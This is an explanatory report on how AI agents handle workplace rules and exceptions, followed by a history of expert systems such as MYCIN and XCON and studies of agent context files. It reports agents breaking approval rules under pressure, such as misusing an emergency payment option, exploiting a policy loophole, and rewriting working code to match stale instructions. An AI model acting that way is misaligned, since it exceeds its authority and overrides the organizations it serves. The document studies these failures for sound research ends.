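*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds 40 return requests around unclear parts of Amazon's real return policy, such as what counts as "unused". GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B often disagreed about identical cases, though each was more consistent with itself. Two people who judged which outcomes were plausible for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially. Telling an agent to follow this policy literally would not settle such cases, because the wording supports more than one answer.

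### The case for following the rule

An organization may have good reasons to want an agent that doesn't make exceptions. An auditor can check whether an agent followed a written rule much more easily than whether it used good judgment. Exceptions can also be unfair. In simulations by Borkakoty and colleagues, extraverted and neurotic customers got more favorable outcomes than agreeable ones. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict compliance may be better when exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many people.

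Agents also make exceptions they shouldn't. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presented 97 office scenarios in which an agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures and have only one. The approvers were away and the agent could not contact anyone, so the right response was to do what it could, stop and report. The November study tested 12 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 and gpt-oss-120b.

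| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The pressure consisted of instructions to finish the task and automatic messages that sent the agent back to work when it stopped early. In 98.3% of violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Agents most often got around a rule by using an emergency option meant for other circumstances. One agent noted that the documents reserved such an option for "re-sending a payment the bank returned" and then used it anyway. Models differed widely. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

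These agents seem too lax, and the models that refused to spend an extra cent seem too strict, but both results would make sense if models give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt. In the flour scenario the prompt contained the limit, whereas here it contained the goal and the rule was in a document. The same agent could then be too strict about a friend's $10 limit and too lax about the finance department's two signatures. A rule in an organization's handbook may therefore not be enough, even if the agent reads the handbook.

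Models may also misapply exceptions that a policy does allow. *SafePyramid* (2026) found in June that models judging content against written policies often saw a phrase that resembled an exception but missed the context that ruled the exception out. Some of these difficulties may be temporary. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly answered all 74 questions about a set of rules with nested exceptions, where models had failed weeks earlier.

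Dekker described a double bind in which people can cause harm by sticking to a procedure that no longer fits or by departing from it without knowing enough, and may be blamed either way. He therefore did not think people should simply adapt rules as they see fit. He illustrated the double bind with a 1998 airliner crash near Halifax, Nova Scotia, which killed all 229 people aboard. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly, while the captain insisted on working through the checklists. But Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2003 that the fire had spread too fast for any choice by the crew to have brought the plane down safely at Halifax. The case shows that even afterward, people can misjudge whether departing from a procedure would have helped.

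Besides obeying a rule or improvising, a worker can report that the rule can't be followed. *Does accepting that there is a gap between “work-as-imagined” vs “work-as-done” legitimize non-compliance?*, from the Norwegian industry federation Norsk Industri, answers no to the question in its title. It argues that workers should follow the rules and speak up when they can't, so that managers learn where a rule doesn't work. An agent can do this only if it has a way to reach someone and isn't automatically told to continue whenever it stops.

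### Which rules can bend

Three features help separate rules that an agent can sensibly relax from rules it should follow: whether someone could undo the exception, whether the rule has legal force, and whether following the rule would serve its purpose. The table applies them to cases from these studies.

| Case | Could someone undo the exception? | Does the rule have legal force? | Would following it serve its purpose? | Sensible response |
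|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour one cent over the limit | Yes, by repaying the cent | No | Hardly | Buy it and mention the price |
| Return of a shirt that arrived torn | Mostly, since the cost is one refund | In many countries the law favors the customer | No, the customer didn't damage it | Accept the return |
| Same-day food stamps for a family one dollar over the income limit | Only with difficulty | Yes | Only partly, since the family is almost as poor | Refuse same-day payment, use the normal process and tell a supervisor |
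| Payment missing a second signature | Often not | Sometimes | Yes | Stop and report |
| Deleting mailboxes that a lawsuit requires the company to keep | No | Yes | Yes | Stop and report |

The food stamps case shows why the majority's choice is not always a good target for training. In DiSorbo and colleagues' study, 79.1% of people approved the benefits immediately. Their choice was humane, but a caseworker has no authority to change a legal limit.

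Refusing can also do permanent harm. In another of their scenarios, an airline customer with an unchangeable ticket wants to fly home early to say goodbye to a father who is entering a hospice. The airline can easily absorb the cost of a changed ticket, but the customer may not get another chance to see him. An agent that can't approve the change should quickly pass the request to someone who can.

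A stated purpose helps an agent recognize both a needless refusal and a loophole. When Anthropic rewrote the airline policy to state that it was meant to prevent changes by any route, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the upgrade trick. But an agent can also guess a purpose wrongly or incompletely. A $250 approval threshold limits spending, and it also prevents arguments about whether $260 is close enough. If that second purpose matters to the organization, the agent should treat the threshold as exact.

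Models don't reliably weigh these features unless someone tells them to. The 16 models in Shimizu and colleagues' study held back from 92% of non-returnable clothing purchases when given cautious instructions, but only 17% when given permissive ones. The researchers then gave each model a short list of one person's conditions, such as asking first about anything non-returnable. Every model made fewer purchases that the person would not have authorized, and the rate fell by an average of 35 percentage points. The researchers had derived the lists from the test cases, which probably helped, but the best model still bought without permission in 11% of the cases where it should have held back.

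## Why was expert knowledge so hard to write down for earlier AI?

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to write down what specialists know in enough detail for a computer to use it. The programs they built, called expert systems, had no general knowledge to fall back on, so they lacked anything the specialists forgot to mention. The history of these programs is therefore a good source on what people leave out when they explain their work.

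MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, advised physicians on which bacteria were probably infecting a patient and which drugs to give. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. As van Melle explains in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the program worked backward from a goal: it looked up the rules that could settle the goal, treated each unknown condition in those rules as a new goal, and asked the physician when no rule could supply an answer. For example, one rule treats an organism as probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. MYCIN had no rule for working out where a sample came from, so it asked the physician.

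In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe follows one rule through a case. If an organism is gram-negative (a staining test result), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The expert who supplied the rule chose the 0.8. It is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (proved) that expresses how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion.

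In this case, MYCIN has certainty factors of 1.0 that the organism is gram-negative, 0.8 that it is a rod and 0.6 that it is aerobic. All three exceed 0.2, the minimum for a condition to count as true. The conditions together are only as certain as the weakest of them, and MYCIN multiplies that value by the rule's own certainty factor:

min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Suppose another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5. MYCIN adds the new evidence in proportion to the doubt that remains:

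0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

Some of MYCIN's knowledge was local. It listed each drug for treating *Pseudomonas* bacteria with the probability that a sample from Stanford Hospital would respond to it, which was 0.96 for gentamicin and 0.65 for carbenicillin. These numbers came from Stanford's laboratory. Shortliffe notes that another hospital could easily substitute its own, and that Stanford would need to update them as resistance changed.

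### Interview, rule, test, correction

A specialist seldom wrote these rules alone. A knowledge engineer, who understood the program, interviewed the specialist and translated the answers into rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the MYCIN project, describes the cycle that followed:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes them.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that they still come out right.
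4. If any do not, the two discuss the problem and return to step 1.
5. The expert tries new cases until something goes wrong.
6. They return to step 1, or stop if a substantial number of cases have gone well.

Before any of this, the engineer had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions, and the expert had to learn how the program used rules. According to the chapter, the most difficult part was helping the expert organize the subject in the first place, partly because the words experts use with novices are probably too imprecise for a program. Van Melle reports that some experts felt writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent.

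Researchers came to call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, a name usually credited to the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) listed acquiring knowledge among the important problems in designing such systems. *Knowledge Engineering* traces the problem to DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program. Its first version stored even the atomic weight of carbon in its code, so a programmer had to rewrite the code whenever the program needed to handle a new element.

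### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-documented commercial expert system is XCON, originally called R1. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in December 1978. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and worked out how to assemble it. XCON did the same for orders of DEC's VAX-11/780 computers. It added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the components, typically about 90, fitted together.

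McDermott's *The Formative Years* covers the program's early history. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* continues it from inside DEC, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) describes the program after seven years of use.

| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A prototype could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had corrected its mistakes on harder orders |
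| June 1980 | 500 | McDermott's team had rewritten the program |
| December 1980 | 850 | The team had added new abilities and corrections from the factories |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | XCON handled every VAX-11 model made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half of the rules changed each year |

XCON was a success by most standards. In a test in late 1979, six experts reviewed its output for 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them involved details that human configurers didn't work out. But the rules kept multiplying, for several reasons.

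### What the experts and engineers left out

After the prototype worked on simple orders, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but it had only about a third. He had learned the basics from an engineer and two manuals, and most of the missing knowledge concerned special situations. The experts supplied that knowledge only when they saw the program get something wrong. They then explained the error and often mentioned several related points that nobody had asked about.

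For two parts of the job, the experts "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had told him everything. He believed them and wrote those parts as fixed procedures, which his team later had to replace with rules.

*Interaction with Expert*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a program that gave lung cancer as the most likely diagnosis for a 17-year-old with a persistent fever and heart symptoms. She actually had endocarditis, a heart infection. The physician agreed that her symptoms were consistent with lung cancer but said nobody would expect it in a patient so young. The builders then added the missing rules, which used a patient's age to exclude certain cancers.

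The physician could state this rule in one sentence as soon as there was a reason to. In Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge, and much of what XCON's experts left out seems to be the same kind. The growth from 250 rules to 750 is only a rough guide to how much experts omit, because McDermott never meant the prototype to be complete.

Engineers also left out knowledge when they wrote the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) argues that MYCIN's rules linked symptoms to diseases without recording the medical models behind those links or the strategy for using them. These omissions made the rules harder to understand and to modify safely. Some of the strategy was hidden in the order of conditions and questions. MYCIN's builders listed the most common conditions first in each rule so that the program could quickly discard rules that didn't apply, and they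 made it ask certain basic questions at the start because physicians were annoyed when it didn't.

XCON's designers also misunderstood how the factories worked. A main reason for building the program was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, which were about 20% of the total. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made it less useful. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the rest as spares. XCON's diagrams therefore showed a machine that the factory was not going to build. McDermott writes that the complaint "came as something of a shock". Nobody had told him how the work differed from the description he had been given until the program had been in use for six months. Fixing the problem took one person less than a month.

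### Rules that affect other rules

MYCIN's builders hoped that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others. In practice, experts often wanted to see similar rules first, because it is hard to decide whether a piece of evidence deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.8 without comparing it to other evidence. They sometimes also had to know how the program would use a rule before they could predict its effect.

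One expert told Shortliffe that he would ask about the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas* only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*, but that finding them would make him more certain. MYCIN therefore had to try this rule only after all the ordinary rules about the organism's identity. If several rules of this type applied to one organism, their order could change the final certainty factor.

At DEC, adding rules one at a time left XCON with many overlapping rules and some roundabout methods. Four person-months of rewriting cut the number of rules by a third, even though the new version could do more. McDermott thought more rewrites would be necessary. He also found that the program could take on unexpected tasks with almost no change to its existing rules, which suggests that additions didn't always disturb the rest of the program. But by 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, XCON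 was becoming harder to change, and DEC was moving it to a new rule language designed to make it easier to maintain.

### A product line that kept changing

DEC kept introducing products, so XCON's rules would have needed constant updating even if the experts had been able to put everything they knew into words. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system and that one nobody updated would "quickly become obsolete".

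DEC set up a group of 12 people for this work. Three collected data on components, five maintained the program, three dealt with the people who used it, and one managed the group. The programmers took about three months to become proficient in XCON's language, and the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could manage the program alone. DEC later created a 14-week training course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

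Only about a fifth of the problem reports that factories filed on XCON's orders between May and December 1980 concerned knowledge that nobody had yet given the program. According to the group's records, factories filed reports on about 40% of the orders XCON processed in that period. The reports divided fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component descriptions, incorrect rules, missing rules, errors in the order data, and misunderstandings by the person reporting.

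### What a language model changes

A language model removes much of this work, because nobody has to translate a sentence into code or choose a certainty factor for it. The model also starts with general knowledge that MYCIN's builders had to enter piece by piece. Its training data almost certainly includes the fact that lung cancer is extremely rare in teenagers, so a hospital would not need to write that down.

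A language model's training is much less likely to include how often *Pseudomonas* samples at one hospital resisted gentamicin last month, or that one factory ships leftover parts as spares. People still have to notice such facts and state them. A language model's fluency may be a disadvantage here, because the model can fill a gap with something that is usually true elsewhere. By contrast, when MYCIN lacked a rule, it prompted the physician for an answer or drew no conclusion.

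When rules are written in ordinary language, their interactions are easier to handle but harder to check. A model can often reconcile two differently worded instructions without being told which to apply first. But the Stanford researchers could have a program compare each new rule with the existing ones and report exact contradictions, and a page of prose can't be checked that exactly. Another model can look for conflicts in it, but may miss one that depends on local facts not on the page.

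The MYCIN team kept an indexed library of test cases, ran them overnight after changing the rules, and checked which recommendations had changed. An organization can do the same with old tickets whenever someone edits its agents' instructions. This will show whether a new line has broken something, but not whether a once-correct line has gone out of date, because the old tickets are out of date too.

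### Language models as interviewers

Researchers tried early on to automate interviews with experts. Stanford's TEIRESIAS helped an expert find and repair the faulty rule behind a mistake in a particular case. Its builders considered it a successful experiment, but infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely. In 1986, Eshelman and McDermott described MOLE, which helped experts create a set of rules and then find and fill its gaps. The questions in these programs could cover only knowledge that fitted the programs' formats.

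A language model can ask questions on any subject. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (July 2025), Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues tested one as an interviewer in 864 simulations. It had to document a database table by finding out what each column meant, what type of data it held and how people could use it. GPT-4o mini played both the interviewer and the employees of invented companies with 20, 75 or 200 staff. One employee in each company started with all the facts, and a model of how diseases spread determined which colleagues had learned some of them.

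The interviewer began with someone at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it revised its description of the table, scored it from 0 to 10, listed what was missing, and decided whether to ask another question or move on to someone else.

In 94.9% of the simulations, the final description mentioned every column. The researchers call this "full-knowledge recall", but it is easy to achieve because a description could mention a column without explaining it correctly and, according to the paper, the interviewer knew the table's name and columns from the start. An automated judge gave the column descriptions an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.65 for coherence. The interviewer also overrated its own work, giving it an average of 7.4 out of 10, compared with 6.7 when it could see the correct description.

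Encouragingly, the quality of the description hardly depended on whether the interviewer ever reached the employee who knew everything (a correlation of −0.06). It could assemble the facts from people who each knew a few of them. But in the 200-person companies, this took an average of 36 contacts with employees, counting repeat visits. At the quarter of an hour per interruption assumed earlier, documenting one table would take nine hours of staff time.

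The simulation also left out the main difficulty DEC and Stanford had encountered. Each simulated employee had a written list of the facts they knew, so none of their knowledge was tacit, and they couldn't leave something out because it seemed too obvious to mention. The researchers have since begun using the interviewer with real staff at their own employer, the Brazilian company Kunumi. They report early signs of better documentation but give no figures.

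XCON's history suggests that such an interviewer would do better to show people a mistake than to ask what they know. An accountant asked to list everything an agent should know about invoicing might well forget the two days at the end of the month. If the agent showed her a plan to release a change on the 30th, she would probably object at once, and a plan takes much less work to correct than a release. McDermott's experts supplied most of what XCON was missing in the same way, by objecting to its mistakes.

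## Do knowledge bases and context files get used, and do they help?

In the 1990s, many large companies asked employees to add what they had learned to a shared database, where colleagues could look up past projects, sales proposals and good ways of working. This was simpler than building expert systems, but employees often ignored the databases. By the mid-2000s, researchers had a fairly good idea why.

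Writing a useful entry took time, and the benefit usually went to someone else. M. Lynne Markus (2001) explains in *Toward a Theory of Knowledge Reuse* that how much an author must explain depends on the reader. A team that rereads its own records needs little explanation. People who do similar work elsewhere need more, and novices need more still. An analyst who searches the records years later for another purpose may need background that no author would think to include. Unless an employer rewards this extra work, or pays someone to edit and index the entries, people tend to file whatever they wrote for themselves.

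Reading a knowledge base also took effort. A search might return fifty sales proposals with no sign of which had won or which were out of date, so asking the person at the next desk was quicker. People who had once relied on an outdated entry had another reason to ask a colleague instead.

In *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), Gabriel Szulanski studied 122 transfers of best practices within eight companies. He found that poor motivation, which managers often blamed when practices didn't spread, mattered less than other obstacles. Often the receiving unit lacked the background to make sense of the practice, people didn't know exactly why it worked, or the two units had a difficult relationship. The builders of the TEA laser also had trouble knowing which details mattered.

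Using the database did not always help either. In *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance* (2005), Martine Haas and Morten Hansen studied 182 teams at a consulting company that were bidding for contracts. Highly experienced teams were more likely than inexperienced ones to lose a bid if they drew on the company's documents and colleagues' advice. Documents also hurt teams that needed to stand out from competitors. The teams chose how much to consult, so some may have looked for more help because a bid was going badly. But an expert could also plausibly waste time reading what she already knew. In a 2007 paper on the same company, Haas and Hansen reported that documents saved teams time but did not improve the quality of their work, while personal advice improved quality but did not save time.

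### The repair tips at Xerox

Eureka, the database of tips that Xerox built for its photocopier technicians, was a success, as Daniel Bobrow and Jack Whalen describe in *Community Knowledge Sharing in Practice* (2002). Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto had first built an expert system that diagnosed copier faults. Technicians were impressed but didn't expect to use it much, because the faults that delayed them were the ones missing from the manual. They already told each other stories about those faults, so the researchers helped them collect the stories, starting in France.

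A technician who solved an unfamiliar fault wrote a short tip giving the symptoms, cause and repair. Experienced technicians checked each tip before it went out to everyone under its author's name. The technicians preferred this recognition to payment, which might have encouraged people to submit many poor tips.

In Markus's terms, Eureka had the easiest kind of outside reader. Technicians wrote tips for people who did the same job, so a few lines were enough. Each tip came from a real failure, so nobody had to guess what colleagues might want to know. A technician who tried a bad tip found out quickly because the copier still didn't work.

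### When the reader is an agent

A context file has an advantage over any of these databases because the harness loads it at the start of every session, so nobody has to remember that it exists or search for it. This is practical only for short documents. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,303 context files from 1,925 open-source repositories and found median lengths of about 340 to 540 words, depending on the tool. An agent still has to search anything much larger, and it may have no better way than an employee to choose among fifty old proposals.

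Authors also have more reason to write, because a developer who adds a line to the file may see the agent stop making a mistake the same afternoon. In the survey, developers had edited most of the files again after creating them, typically one to three days after the previous change. But they added much more than they removed. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were below 15 words for every tool.

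Missing context is a bigger problem for agents than for people. A technician puzzled by a Eureka tip could find the person who wrote it, but an agent usually can't. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the instructions for agents gave no reason. Context files also cover only part of what a newcomer learns. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues sorted the contents of 332 files into 16 topics, none of which was about the people on the team, its politics or its history. Testing appeared in 76% of the files, architecture in 68% and security in 15%.

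Distrust kept people away from the old databases, but it also protected them from bad entries. Agents are not distrustful enough. Team Agent, for example, cited old notes as binding rules. In October, Xu and Wu (2026) measured the effect of this trust in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects whose context files asked for one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, a file might say to print progress messages with Python's print command after the team had switched to a logging system. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project.

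The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu think this happens because the harness presents the context file as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. This would also help explain why agents in Unfinished-Bench broke rules in internal documents much more often than rules in the user's request. If Xu and Wu are right, moving a rule from the company wiki to a context file would make an agent more likely to follow it, whether or not the rule is still correct.

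### How often the file is wrong

Most context files seem to describe their projects accurately. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders were, from projects of many kinds, and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. When moving or deleting a file made a statement false, developers or their agents corrected the error 61% of the time, mostly in the same change that caused it. The remaining errors tended to stay. But the researchers followed each statement for a median of only 1.7 months, so older files may be less accurate.

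Rules were less reliable as descriptions of the existing code. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code already broke at least 33 (18%) on the day they were written. One team told agents not to import Material UI, a library of interface components, because it was removing the library. The code contained 132 such imports when the team wrote the rule, and 74 later. The rule described the code the team wanted, and the team was right to ask agents to follow it.

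Xu and Wu found that adding one sentence could reverse the agents' behavior. The sentence told them to follow the existing code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, no agent rewrote working code, and every run passed its tests. But in all 40 projects, the documentation was the outdated source. In the Material UI project, the same sentence would presumably lead an agent to keep importing the library that the team was trying to remove.

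An agent can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the rule describes an old habit or a planned change, so somebody has to write that down. The request to report disagreements is useful in either case, since both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs that included it.

### Trials with and without a context file

The largest controlled test of context files found little sign that they help, even if agents read and mostly trust them. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted each task with no context file, with a file it had generated from the repository, and with the developers' file. Automated tests determined whether it succeeded.

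| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Agents did about 4 points better with the developers' files than with the generated ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Neither kind made a significant difference compared with having no file. Generated files also made no significant difference on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which has no developer-written files. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by an average of 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%.

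The agents did use the context files, running more tests and reading more of the code when they had one. When a file mentioned uv, a tool that manages Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, but they almost never used it otherwise. Overviews of the repository, however, did not help them reach the relevant code sooner. Modern coding agents navigate repositories well, so an overview may be like the documents that Haas and Hansen's experienced teams consulted.

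Another test supports this explanation by showing that a summary of the documentation is useful mainly when the agent can't read the documentation. When the researchers removed all the other documentation from the repositories and ran three of the agents again, the generated files now improved success by an average of 2.7% and tended to do better than the developers' files.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result in July with newer models. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15 tasks from three Python repositories, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, attempted 17. The agents worked with no context file, with the developers' context file in every prompt, or with wiki pages they could open when needed. Claude Code passed the tests in 53% of runs with neither the file nor the wiki, and in 56% with either one. Codex passed in 59% of runs with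 neither, 57% with the file and 53% with the wiki.

These 288 runs are weaker evidence than they appear, because most tasks were so easy or so hard that an agent always passed or always failed. Khatri estimates that the study would have missed even a 30-point improvement about four times in ten. The failures are more informative. Khatri examined several solutions that had narrowly failed and found no missing fact that a context file could have supplied. In one, the agent found the relevant rule in the code but applied it incorrectly. Khatri then reran two of these tasks with and without the files, and the files never turned a failure into a pass.

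The files may have saved some time. One repository's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, the sort of thing a colleague would mention on a newcomer's first day. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per task without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt and 1.7 times with the wiki. The comparison covers only four tasks, and the differences could be due to chance.

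*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) found a larger saving. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreated 124 small changes from ten repositories with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, its median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and it wrote about 17% fewer tokens. The median total of tokens read and written hardly changed. The researchers checked a sample of Codex's changes for obvious failures but didn't measure whether the changes were correct.

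It is not clear why one group found savings and another found higher costs. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines and files that covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks involved changes averaging 119 lines, and part of the extra cost came from agents following instructions in the files to run tests. Some of those tests may have been worthwhile, but they counted only as a cost unless they changed the final result.

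### What these trials could not detect

Gloaguen and colleagues wanted their tasks to be fair, so they had a model rewrite each request with precise specifications. The rewritten requests therefore supplied much of the missing information that a context file might have provided. That information clearly mattered. When the researchers rewrote SWE-bench tasks in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without a context file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%.

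The rewritten requests don't fully explain why generated files didn't help, because those files also didn't help in the main SWE-bench comparison, which used the original requests. But a generated file contains only what a model could find in the repository. Developers' files can supply rules that aren't written there, but the researchers tested those files only with the rewritten requests.

The scoring also left out much of what local knowledge affects, because a test typically checks that a program gives the right answer, and most local knowledge concerns other things. For example, no test of the rounding error would show any benefit from a line about the end of the month. Gloaguen and colleagues also loosened the tests for 25 tasks so that they would not reject solutions over details such as the exact wording of an error message. That makes sense for measuring correctness, but a team's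 conventions often govern such details.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, came closer to measuring this benefit in October. They used programming tasks with two correct solutions, wrote tests that accepted both, and separately recorded which one the agent chose. In four open-source projects, they set up the existing code to return plain data. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol to add a feature, with or without a rule in the context file that new features should wrap their data in an extra layer. The agents produced working code with the extra layer in 0 of 120 runs without the rule and 117 of 120 with it, a difference that would barely have shown in the test results alone.

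Without a rule, agents mostly copied nearby code. In a small project built for the experiment, four agents adopted a convention in 347 of 360 runs when all three existing files for the feature they were extending used it. When three files for a neighboring feature used it instead, they adopted it in only 13 of 360. This helps explain why context files often seem unnecessary, since an agent will probably pick up a convention that the code around its task already follows. The file matters when the nearby code is a bad example or there is no nearby code.

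Many conventions are harder to state than a data format. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in Django, a framework for building websites, that could make a database search return the same record more than once. An early fix used the distinct() command and passed the tests, but was later withdrawn because it failed with one type of database. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different fix. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro also used distinct() and passed the benchmark's tests, repeating a mistake that any developer who remembered the discussion would have recognized.

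Yu and colleagues extracted 1,787 design constraints from code reviews in six projects and linked them to 495 tasks. On the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, agents passed the tests 70% to 76% of the time, but at most about half of their solutions met all the relevant constraints. Passing the tests barely predicted whether a solution would meet the constraints. The benchmark in *SWE-Gate* (2026) also checks the two separately, with one test for the repair and another for a reviewer's requirement in each task.

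Telling the agents about the constraints reduced the share of violations by at most 6.35 percentage points. The share stayed above 30%, even though the researchers had selected the constraints that applied to each task, which no general context file could do. A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes, but the contrast with Zhu and colleagues' near-perfect result is plausible. Wrapping data in an extra layer takes no judgment, whereas a design constraint may apply only in some circumstances, which the agent has to recognize.

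### Following the file in real projects

Agents outside the laboratory seem to follow context files less consistently. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (November 2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues compared instructions in 621 versions of context files with changes that agents had made in 268 repositories. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant change and 37.3% in none.

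The second figure is probably too high. Language models wrote the scripts that checked the changes, and when the researchers inspected 94 scripts by hand, only 71% correctly checked the instruction. A common fault was treating an example as a requirement, so a change could follow the instruction and still fail. However, many scripts counted a change as compliant when they found no evidence either way. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, so an instruction could also easily end up at 0% or 100%.

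Some of the difference may be real, because Zhu and colleagues tested one clear rule at a time, while the files in this study contained an average of 24 instructions. The study also had to leave out many instructions about how to work, because a finished change doesn't normally show whether the agent followed them. For example, it doesn't normally show whether the agent ran the linter, a program that checks code for style and likely errors.

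### What to put in the file

The best-supported advice is to leave out what an agent can easily find for itself. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only specific requirements that the project's other documentation lacks. Ghimire and Damian found that a list of folders is usually accurate, but such a list seems to do little good. Projects with almost no documentation are an exception to this advice.

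There is less evidence about length. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that nobody had tested popular advice such as keeping a file below about 300 lines. According to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), a comparison of formats, lengths and structures found limited differences, although agents followed instructions less well as sessions went on. Gloaguen and colleagues found no link between a file's length and success. Long files are still harder for people to check, which may be the better reason to keep them short.

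Rules should be explicit about what they override. In Zhu and colleagues' small project, all the existing code used one convention and the researchers wanted the other. A written rule that took precedence over the existing code worked in 59 of 60 runs. A code example alone, which is easy to mistake for one more way of doing things, worked in 38.

The table gives lines that would suit the company with the invoicing code. The evidence for them varies and comes almost entirely from software projects.

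| Line in the context file | Why include it | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| "The full test suite takes 20 minutes. Run only the tests for the part you changed." | The agent would otherwise learn this by waiting | Suggestive: one agent on one repository |
| "New reports use the new date format. This overrides the older code, which we are replacing." | Nearby code would mislead the agent | Strong for simple conventions |
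| "Do not use distinct() for this search. It failed with one of our databases." | The tests accept a solution that the team has already rejected | Mixed: advice on design reduced violations only slightly |
| "Do not release invoicing changes in the last two days of a month. The accountants are closing the books. Finance can make exceptions." | Nothing in the code reveals the rule | Indirect: agents usually kept to limits stated in their instructions, but these trials did not test rules about timing |
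| "If this file and the code disagree, tell us." | It helps the team find stale lines | Good for reporting: both agents did so in every run |

A team can add a line whenever something goes wrong, as the Xerox technicians did, rather than thinking of them all in advance. Ghimire and Damian report that Cai and colleagues checked the code affected by 160 changes to agents' rules and found that it followed the rules more often afterward. If rerunning the failed task shows that a new line makes no difference to anything the team cares about, the team can remove it, which also keeps the file from growing with every edit.

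## How does an agent find out who knows what?

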